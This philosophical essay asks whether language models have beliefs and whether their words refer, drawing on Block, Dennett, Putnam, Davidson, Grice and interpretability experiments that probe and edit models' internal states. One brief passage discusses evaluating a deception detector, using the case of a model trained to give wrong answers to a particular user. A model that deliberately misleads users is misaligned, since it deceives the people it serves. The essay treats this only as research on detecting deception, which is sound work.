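In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He thinks the test makes a poor definition of intelligence, by which he means the ability to think or reason at all, because it depends on the judge. Some judges are gullible, and others might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. He therefore offers his opponents a better definition, on which being intelligent means having the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of typed remarks. He grants that somebody could define "sensibly" without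 mentioning minds. He includes the word "capacity" to cover people who are paralysed or who choose to play dumb.

He then describes a machine that meets this definition.

1. A team of programmers considers every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are only so many ways to fill an hour with letters.
2. The programmers keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
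3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is over.

If the judge types "It is pouring outside" and later asks whether to take an umbrella, the machine recommends one, because the programmers kept only strings with sensible advice. The machine only matches letters against a list. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that being able to converse sensibly is therefore not enough for thought.

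The example refutes only that claim. Block agrees that we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, but says this can mislead us. In one of his illustrations, a man called Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other's board. Block rules out one kind of inner process but leaves many others open, since he doesn't think everything intelligent must work as we do. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our scientific journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent merely because their minds worked on different principles.

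The machine fails because it does so little with the words, not because its replies belong to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun, but Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process. If so, the machine is not a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. For instance, a machine with a fixed list might be unable to discuss this morning's news. Block answers that ignorance of the news is not stupidity, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. He also extends the example to a robot. If its eyes deliver pictures made of a limited number of dots,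 it could see only finitely many sequences of pictures in an hour, so programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for each.

### How long the list would be

Even a very modest version of the machine is impossible to build. Suppose the language has only 1,000 words, and a conversation lasts for only 100 words, counting both speakers. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 1,000 words, so the number of strings is

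$$1000^{100} = 10^{300}.$$

Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, $10^{100}$ strings would remain. Block also describes a smaller design that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the words, this machine must store replies for up to $1000^{50} = 10^{150}$ sequences. Block's own rough estimate for an hour's conversation in ordinary English is $10^{1500}$ strings.

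The numbers that make up a large language model, by contrast, fit on a few ordinary disks, so when somebody tells the model about the rain, it isn't finding the conversation in a complete list. It must work out its replies by some method that exploits what different conversations have in common. Real conversation therefore remains good evidence of a better inner process than looking up replies. A long conversation on unexpected subjects is much better evidence than a short one, because each further word multiplies the length of the list by a thousand.

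The calculation does not show what the better method is. Block suggests that a machine with a fairly small list and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well in a Turing test as many people, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

He accepts that his machine may be physically impossible, but denies that this matters. His opponents are defining intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, including cases that the laws of physics forbid. The size of the list therefore doesn't save their definition, although it is a good reason to accept the practice of judging machines by talking to them.

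In 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of the argument by amending the definition of intelligence. A system would now be intelligent if it can reply sensibly without relying on a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. This excludes the lookup-table machine, which interpretationism alone would have to credit with beliefs. Block replies that the amendment concedes his point, because it adds a condition on how the system produces its replies. He also finds it unclear. If the system has to avoid explosive search altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since our brains may only put off the explosion long enough for everyday life. If putting it off is enough, some version of his machine may count too.

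Block's first point seems right. Someone who accepts the amendment can no longer say that actual and possible behaviour is all that matters. His further example is less convincing. He imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a philosopher's body and so predicts what the philosopher would type. It needs no explosive search, and Block thinks it is arguably not doing philosophy. But this computer would reproduce, step by step, everything that happens in the philosopher's brain, and many people who are sure about the list will be unsure about the computer. Block admits that his case here is incomplete.

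### A state that carries information and guides action

Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and that he wishes he could say more about what that richness is. Other philosophers have a more definite theory, that to believe it is raining is to be in an inner state that carries the information that it is raining and guides what one does. The woman who reaches for her umbrella has such a state in her brain, and the same state would lead her to bring in the washing.

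The lookup-table machine has something a little like this. Once the judge has mentioned the rain, the machine's place in its list depends on that remark and determines all its later replies. But it has no single state that it enters whenever somebody mentions rain. A conversation that opens with "It is pouring outside" and one that opens with "Good morning. It is pouring outside" lead to separate parts of the list. To make the machine treat the day as dry, a programmer would have to rewrite an astronomical number of entries individually. If a system had a belief about the rain, we would expect one change to alter its advice about umbrellas, washing and cricket.

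Goldstein and Levinstein divide the theory into two tests for ChatGPT and similar systems. The first is whether a model has internal representations of the world. They take five conditions from rival theories of representation: the inner states must carry information about the world, cause the model's output, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They conclude that language models meet all five and have robust internal representations. The second test is whether a model has stable dispositions to act, so that the best explanation of what it prints is that it is pursuing goals. The way models play games suggests that they form plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not find the evidence decisive, and they give this question much less space than the first.

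The second test matters because a representation isn't yet a belief, as Dennett's sheik and his unread encyclopaedia illustrate.

Testing people's dispositions is easier, since we can pay them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a standard method for finding out how sure someone is of a claim. She announces a probability $x$, and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is $p$, she can expect to receive

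$$p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right]+(1-p)\left(1-x^2\right),$$

which is highest when $x=p$. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain expects 79 cents if she says so, but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. Honesty pays, as long as she wants money. A language model cannot spend money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal their beliefs. That was truer of the chatbots of 2024 than it is of systems that run programs and carry out long tasks. But a model has one advantage over a person as a subject of study, which is that researchers can read and change every number inside it.

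They therefore propose to look for an inner state that marks a sentence as true or false, and they set four standards for it.

| Standard | What it requires | Applied to "it is raining" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly matches the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. | After a reliable report of rain, the state marks the sentence as true. After a report of clear skies, it marks it as false. |
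| Coherence | The state respects logic and does not depend on wording. | "Rain is falling" gets the same mark, and "it is not raining" gets the opposite one. |
| Uniformity | The model uses the same state, coded in the same way, for every subject. | The method that reads the mark for rain also works for capital cities and sums. |
| Use | The state affects what the model does. | If researchers change the mark from true to false, the model stops recommending an umbrella. |

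A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them overall, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. None of the standards is enough alone. A state could be highly accurate and perfectly coherent while tracking what most Westerners believe, or what is true and easy to check online, rather than truth itself. Researchers can measure accuracy only on well-settled questions, where both of these coincide with the truth.

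Herrmann and Levinstein defend the demand for accuracy against the objection that it is unfair, since a deceived person can have sensible beliefs that are all false. They reply that true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. If a state is usually wrong and its mistakes make no difference to performance, calling it a belief explains nothing. They add that interpreters of an unknown language also have to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

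### Finding a state and showing that it is used

A network processes text in a long series of stages. At each stage it holds a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. To see what the activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from an activation alone.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is an early experiment from 2023, in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then used probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

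That result alone does not show that the model keeps track of the board. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and computed the position from them. Or the model might contain a record of the board that plays no part in choosing its moves. To rule out both possibilities, Li and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different colour on a square, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so the model was using what the probes had found. However, later work suggests that some of Othello-GPT's skill comes from a collection of rules of thumb that works alongside its model of the board.

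Researchers who looked for truth in the activations of ordinary language models ran into a different problem, which was negation. In one early study, probes could accurately tell true sentences from false ones, but none of the sentences contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance. Those probes had not found the model's view of what is true, because a state that marks "it is raining" and "it is not raining" the same way can't be a belief about the rain.

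More recent results are better. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. In large models, probes separated truth from falsehood well, and pushing the activations in a probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behaviour. Probes trained on varied material found a direction that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They take the results to support the view that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including undemanding forms of functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. That seems fair for those accounts, but given how the earlier probes failed, moderate coherence is a real weakness in a candidate for belief.

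### Turning a spider into an ant

A probe finds only what its designer trains it to find. A team at Anthropic developed a method that needs no such list of targets, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it the Jacobian lens. It finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either at once or later in the text. In outline, they measured how a small change in an activation $h_\ell$ at stage $\ell$ affects the activations $h_{\text{final}}$ at the last stage, where the model chooses its words, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

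$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in one particular sentence.

The words on this list often appear in neither the question nor the answer. Given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" before it answers. Given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, goes through 21, 42 and 49 at successively later stages.

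Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these states. They measured how strongly an activation pointed in the "spider" direction and in the "ant" direction, swapped the two values, and changed nothing else. The model now answered 6. Across fifty questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

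Exchanging the answers directly had an effect at later stages than exchanging the animals. This is what one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs, and it counts against the worry that the "ant" direction already contains a little of the number 6. Exchanging France for China also changed answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This is close to what we wanted from a belief about rain, a single state with many uses. But over a larger set of such exchanges, only 76 out of 192 succeeded, or 101 with a stronger intervention.

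Another of their experiments shows most clearly that a model may not be using a state that researchers can read. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and set it several tasks, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state. The model now said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence inserted into the text. The state therefore controlled what the model said about the language but not which language it wrote in, and this pattern held across eight passages.

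It is hard to say what that model believed about the passage. Its reports suggest it believed the passage was in French, but the way it continued the text suggests it took the passage to be in Spanish. The experiment shows that a model's statements and its other behaviour can depend on different states, so anyone who holds that beliefs guide action has to say which actions count. It is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's own account of its beliefs.

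When the team suppressed the ten strongest such directions at each point across a wide range of stages, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that needed an unspoken step, but it could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. It did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then contained the information that the suppressed states would have held.

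The basic version of the method covers only concepts that have a single token, and it finds little that makes sense in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete. Their main results come from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an openly available one. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work as outsiders in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but the report was still changing as they wrote, partly in answer to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

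A more basic limit on what the lens can show about belief is that a word such as "spider" is not true or false. In one test, the team asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the lens as it copied. The model had no belief about oranges that explained this. Similarly, "rain" might appear because the model takes it to be raining, because somebody has told it to think about rain, or because it is reading a story in which a character thinks it is raining.

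Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied that last possibility. They told models that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup. These models seem to store both colours in the same kind of slot, with a separate mechanism that selects the one the question calls for. In three open models, the researchers transplanted the contents of the slot from a question about belief to a question about reality, or the other way round. This moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the transplanted colour, which suggests that the slot does not record whether a colour is the real one or the one Anna believes.

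So a researcher who finds "raining" in such a slot also needs to know what the selecting mechanism does with it before she can tell whether the model takes it to be raining. This experiment concerns facts that the model had just read, so it does not show how models store what they learned in training.

### Could two systems behave alike and believe different things?

Everybody agrees that they could, if "behave alike" means behaving alike so far. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The same question applies to a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It could be trying to mislead Alice,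 but a trained reflex seems more likely. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances, for example by seeing whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. They warn that the answer may be hard to find for present language models, and that in the worst case there may be no definite answer.

An interpretationist can accept all of this, because the two explanations of the dog's whining predict different behaviour in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Block disagrees with interpretationism about a much stranger case, in which two systems would behave identically in every possible situation. He says one might think while the other only looked things up. Dennett's view, without his amendment, would not allow the two systems to differ in this way.

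Such a pair is unlikely to turn up in a laboratory. A more realistic pair would be two language models that give equally good advice on a rainy day. One has a single state that stands for the rain and affects all its answers, while the other has separate rules for umbrellas, washing and cricket. When somebody eventually asks about something those rules don't cover, such as whether to water the tomatoes, the second model will probably get it wrong. We could predict this by looking inside the models. In practice, then, the two sides will usually agree about which model has the better claim to believe that it is raining. But the interpretationist will say that the model's success with new questions makes it a believer, while Block's side will say that the success is only a sign that it is one.

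Researchers who look inside a model still rely on behaviour. They identify a state as one about rain by seeing which texts produce it, and they show that the model uses that state by changing it and watching what the model prints.

The two views would conflict if a model kept answering every new question as a believer would, but researchers searched it thoroughly and found no state that met the four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require such a state, but they say that without one, describing language models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. Dennett would reply that the description was already useful because it had allowed people to predict all those answers.

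## The view that meaning needs ties to the world

Some philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on how the thinker is connected to the thing itself. On this view, a system's output and the relations among its inner states are not enough to give it thoughts about rain. Suppose researchers find a state in the language model that conforms to logic and guides its advice about umbrellas, washing and cricket. They call it a belief about rain because sentences about rain produce it. These philosophers would object that the model lacks the necessary connection to rain, because it has only dealt with the word "rain".

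### An ant's portrait of Churchill

Putnam (1981), in *Brains in a Vat*, the opening chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, describes an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He thinks most people would say, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. It has never seen him or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him. The answer would be the same if the track had happened to spell his name.

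A shape does not refer to anything just by being the right shape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says Putnam adopted the condition that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. Most later disagreement is about which connections are appropriate.

Putnam had already argued, in 1975, that what goes on inside a speaker doesn't settle what the speaker's words mean either. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells his example for computer scientists. On a planet called Twin Earth, everything looks and feels as it does here, but the liquid in the rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have said the same things about "water", drawn the same conclusions and had the same pattern of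 thoughts. Yet the woman's word refers to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, because those are the liquids that people around them have been talking about.

Putnam then considers a Turing test for reference, in which a judge uses conversation to decide whether a machine's words refer to anything. He thinks a machine could pass without referring. It might talk charmingly about apples without eyes to see one or hands to pick one up. People have habits that lead from apples to words, as when someone notices an apple and says so, and from words to apples, as when someone says she will buy some and goes to the shop. The machine only gets from words to other words. Two such machines could go on passing each other's tests even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam accepts that the machine is indirectly connected to apples through programmers who have eaten them, but he considers this connection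 far too weak for reference.

### More than a wire

Even a cheap sensor is causally connected to the weather, so a theory of belief must require more than a causal connection. In *Machines and the Mental*, Dretske (1985) wrote that he lacked many skills and much knowledge, but nothing essential to being a rational agent, whereas even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential. He claimed that people respond to what symbols mean, while machines respond only to the symbols themselves. He later illustrated the difference with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass, which would have broken whatever her words meant.

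Dretske (1986) similarly argues in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* that symbols are information in the true sense only if they have some relevance for whoever is manipulating them. When a bank's computer subtracts 50 from a customer's balance, the numerals matter a good deal to the customer but not at all to the computer.

But it is not obvious how meaning could affect people either. Beckermann (1989), in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (roughly, "understanding meaning as the mark of the mental"), objects that merely having a meaning is not one of a symbol's causal properties, even when a person reads it. If a visitor sees IT IS RAINING and goes back for her umbrella, she does so because of a fact about her, since a visitor who knows no English would see the same meaningful line and walk out into the rain.

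In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske uses learning to explain how a physical creature could respond to meaning. A bird eats a monarch butterfly, is sick, and avoids monarchs from then on. A state in its brain that indicated monarchs has gained control over what the bird does because of what it indicated. The account also allows for mistakes, which are hard to explain if representing something is simply carrying information about it. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for Dretske, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of a learning period. If the bird later avoids a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch, it has misrepresented it as one.

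In *Turing's Test* (1990), Donald Davidson objects that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and that a judge who sees only the answers can't tell whether it does. To find out, she must also be able to see what causes the answers in a world she shares with the computer. Elsewhere he explains why sharing matters. When somebody says "rain", the causes include a cloud, falling drops, light entering the eye and activity in the optic nerve. The rain stands out among these causes because another person responds to it too, and each can see the other responding. Davidson compares this to triangulation, in which a surveyor locates a distant point from two positions.

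Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, leaves an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy walks to his house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson, who emphasised history, accepted that the copy has no thoughts and means nothing by its sounds, because it never learned its words from anything. Many people find this incredible, since no test of the copy's behaviour or brain would distinguish it from Davidson. A better view is probably that the copy soon acquires beliefs about the house in front of it, even if it has none about people it has never met.

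Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts part of Davidson's premise: John's concept of his friend Bob consists partly in a causal connection to Bob, and John's double on Twin Earth has a concept of a different man. But Kuczynski denies that a thing has to be causally embedded in its surroundings to be rational at all. If he is right, an isolated machine that couldn't think about Bob might still be able to think about other things, such as numbers.

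### How the rain programs do

We can now compare the fixed-line program, the sensor program and a language model that receives nothing but text.

| Program | Putnam: do things lead to words, and words to action? | Dretske: does what the words mean matter to the program? | Davidson: can an observer see what in the shared world prompts the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-line | Neither | No. It would run in the same way if the line meant that the library was shut. | No. The only prompt is somebody starting it. |
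| Sensor | Rain leads to words, but the words lead to no action. | No. Visitors use the information, and the program has no use for it. | Partly. She can see that water prompts the line, but only one kind of event ever prompts anything. |
| Text-only language model | Neither | Doubtful. Training shaped its inner states to predict text, not to deal with rain. | No. The prompt she sees is always more text. |

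The sensor program has the best connection to rain, but in every other way it is much less like a believer than the language model. It can't draw a conclusion from the rain or recommend an umbrella. So a tie to the world is at most one ingredient of belief. An engineer could also give the language model such a tie in an afternoon, by connecting it to the sensor so that the word "wet" or "dry" appeared at the start of every conversation.

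### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that language models lack ties to the world is from 2020, before most people had used one. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at noticing statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

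The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, it can send back the kind of praise that B used to send. But when a bear attacks and A asks what to do with a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. They conclude that a system trained only on form, the marks themselves, cannot learn that relation.

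The story has turned out to be a poor forecast. When Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, its replies were useless, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. These chatbots were trained on many accounts of bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. Still, good advice doesn't refute the conclusion about meaning. Putnam's machine also talked well, and he denied that it referred to apples.

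Text also constrains its own interpretation more than people tend to think, as codebreakers know. Suppose somebody replaces each letter of an English message with another letter, using the same substitution throughout. There are 26! possible keys, about $4\times10^{26}$. By a method that Claude Shannon published in 1949, the number of wrong keys that would still turn $n$ letters into readable English is about

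$$26!\times 2^{-3.2n},$$

where 3.2 is a rough figure for the number of bits by which each letter of English is predictable. This falls below one at 28 letters. Almost any longer message has only one sensible reading.

A codebreaker tests each key by checking whether it produces English, which she already understands. The octopus has millions of letters but no such language to compare with what it hears. It can learn that "rain" goes with "umbrella" and "wet". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning consists of such relations among concepts. If so, a text-only model can have a good deal of meaning. Twin Earth is the obvious difficulty for this view, because the relations there are the same as on Earth but the reference is different. A vast text might have only one plausible interpretation in our world and still fit some other world just as well.

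Bender and Koller say that a system that has read only the text of Java programs could not learn what the programs do when they run. But published programs often come with unit tests, which state the result a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding as well as form. Systems that run the code they write have somewhat more grounding than such a learner.

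### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that form alone doesn't fix reference, but deny that form is all a language model gets. The text it learns from consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and the words have that history even if the model can't trace it.

Their main example is Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke texts the claim to a friend. His only substantive belief about "Peano" is true only of Gödel, yet he has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. He has never met either man and could not tell them apart. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell a beech from an elm still say something false if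 they point at an elm and call it a beech.

Luke has no experience with Peano, so if a language model learns from the same sentence and prints the same mistake, its own lack of experience with Peano can't be what stops the name from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen think the question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, though they don't claim to have settled it. Membership may require an intention, at least an implicit one, to use words as others do. A small child meets that requirement without being able to explain it, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against setting a higher standard for models.

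They end with Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and sends messages straight from his brain. He becomes a fluent user and writes "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that Izzy has joined our community and can refer to Peano. Isolation alone, then, does not prevent reference. But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out, which may be why we so readily count him as one of us, so the example helps less with a system whose wants are in doubt.

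Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's words can refer even if it belongs to no community. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the copy has the right causal connection to what the biographer wrote.

Most of a model's sentences are not copies, so the argument must also cover new text. If a program copies single words at random from its data, the words refer, but "Shakespeare was born in 1564" would appear only by accident, like a sentence blown into sand by the wind. A program that copies a whole sentence and changes the name might instead print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new, but it is false, so it must mean something. Its words inherit their meaning from earlier uses, and its structure comes from the copied sentence.

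A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models pass on the intelligibility of their training text. Models trained on intelligible text almost always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. On this account, when a language model prints IT IS RAINING, the sentence means that it is raining, even if the model has no thoughts.

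In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière focus on the vectors (lists of numbers) inside a model rather than the words it prints. They argue that a vector is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and the system's development gave it the function of carrying that information. Training a model to predict text does not obviously give its vectors such a function. Training on human ratings may, because raters prefer true answers, which gives the model a standard that depends on the world.

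Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this further training also seem to produce meaningful text. This is a good objection to the view that the meaning of the printed words depends on human ratings. It has less force against a claim about vectors, because a machine can print meaningful words without having any vectors, as the photocopier does when its words refer to Shakespeare.

### Cameras, code and clicks

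Shanahan's 2024 argument about belief starts from his distinction between a bare language model and the larger system around it. An encyclopaedia contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but it knows this only in a figurative sense. He thinks the same is true of a bare model. In his view, a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from that world, and a bare model has no means of doing so. A simple chatbot built on one is not much closer to meeting this condition, because its only evidence is text from a user.

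He leaves open whether a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He says the word "belief" becomes less misleading when a system can look things up and correct itself, check its statements against images, or act through a robot. But he is cautious about each addition. A system that says a picture shows a dog may be responding to a kennel in the picture. A robot that fetches a sponge on request still learned its language from text, not by talking to people while doing things with them.

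Much of what Shanahan treated as an addition is now ordinary. The leading assistants of 2025 and 2026 accept photographs, search the web, run programs and operate a computer by reading the screen and moving the pointer. Their inputs and outputs are no longer only text. Given a photograph of a wet street, such an assistant can print "It is raining" and move a picnic in somebody's calendar. It has, in a limited form, Putnam's habits leading from things to words and from words to action. A person watching the same screen can also see what prompts the system's words, which partly meets Davidson's condition.

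A system's words are tied most closely to the world when they are about the computer itself. A system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault has learned of its mistake from the program itself. When it reports that it has deleted a file, it can check the disk to see whether the report is true. It may well have a better claim to beliefs about files than to beliefs about rain, which it has access to only through pictures and forecasts.

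Developers now reward models not only for answers that people like but also for writing code that passes its tests or for completing a task. This fits Mollo and Millière's condition, because training is more likely to preserve states that help a model get something right. In their view, grounding depends on how a state acquired its function, and images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

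Adding a camera does not answer every critic. Searle's response to the robot case, that the program receives pictures as more symbols, applies equally to a phone camera. Dretske could say that getting the weather wrong still has no consequences for the system. A camera also does not provide the accountability that Fenoglio requires.

Even so, a camera makes some questions easier to test. If the system has learned only that umbrellas go with the word "rain", a photograph of people using umbrellas as sunshades should fool it. If it says the day is dry and points to the shadows, it is using the picture in a more discriminating way. A system that believed it was raining would look for more evidence, or at least become less sure, if someone told it that the street was wet because a lorry had washed it.

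### Reference without belief

Even if a system's words refer, we can't safely infer that it believes something. In the arguments from history, a speaker needs very little for a word to refer. Luke's word refers to Peano almost regardless of what Luke believes, so we learn very little about his beliefs from the fact that it refers. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Bender and Koller were asking mainly what a system can learn from text. One can consistently hold that the octopus understands nothing and that its messages are about coconuts.

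Lederman and Mahowald think that referring to something with a newly invented name is evidence of belief. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so it could not have inherited its reference from earlier use.

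Lederman and Mahowald look for some human intention that could give the name its reference. The developers' general aims might supply it, just as the makers of a precise thermometer intend every reading to stand for a temperature, including readings nobody has thought of. But if one team built a model to chat and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names. The user might intend the name to stand for whoever fits the description, but a random generator could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising answer is that readers supply the reference, but they doubt it can explain why a sentence formed in the sand by the wind means nothing, since people can read that too.

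A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. If interpretationism is true, the success of that explanation is evidence that the model has intentions. On this view, whether the model has beliefs also depends on how well attributing them predicts what it does, not on the causal history of its words.

A less ambitious explanation is that the new name may borrow its reference from the phrases in the clues. "French Revolution", "Committee of Public Safety" and the others have their own histories, and together they identify Robespierre. To decide between the two explanations, it would help to know whether the model had selected Robespierre before it wrote the first clue or the clues only gradually came to fit him.

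## Who says what a talking machine prints

A name that a model has just invented may refer to Robespierre even if nobody has told anyone anything about him. Telling requires both a meaningful sentence and somebody who uses it to communicate something. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what that involves.

### What a speaker has to intend

In *Meaning* (1957), Grice first sets aside a kind of meaning that needs no speaker. Spots on a child's face mean measles because measles causes them. A person means something in another way. According to Grice, she has to intend that:

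1. her audience will respond in a particular way, for example by coming to believe that it is raining;
2. the audience will recognise that she intends this;
3. this recognition will be part of their reason for responding.

Grice explains the third condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would reach the same conclusion if he had found the photograph by accident, so the man's intention doesn't matter to him. If the man shows him a drawing of the same scene instead, Mr X learns something from it only if he takes the man to be telling him something.

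The programmer who wrote the fixed-line program may not have told anyone anything. Suppose she only wanted to check that the screen worked. A hotel porter later finds the program and starts it on wet mornings so that guests will take umbrellas. He meets all of Grice's conditions, so he is the speaker, and the programmer is like the printer of a greetings card. If he starts the program on a dry morning as a joke, he is lying. The program behaves in the same way every time, so testing it could not reveal whether anyone is speaking or who the speaker is.

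The sensor program may print its line while everyone responsible for it is asleep, so that nobody at that moment intends a visitor to believe it is raining. But the engineers had a general intention that whenever the line appeared, visitors would believe it, partly because they recognised the display as a notice. This seems enough to make the engineers, or the owner they worked for, the speaker. The line also works a little like Grice's photograph, since a visitor who knew about the wire could infer that the sensor was wet whatever anyone had intended. If somebody hoses down the roof, the owner has told visitors something false that nobody responsible for the program believed. So a screen can display what somebody says without expressing anyone's belief about today's weather.

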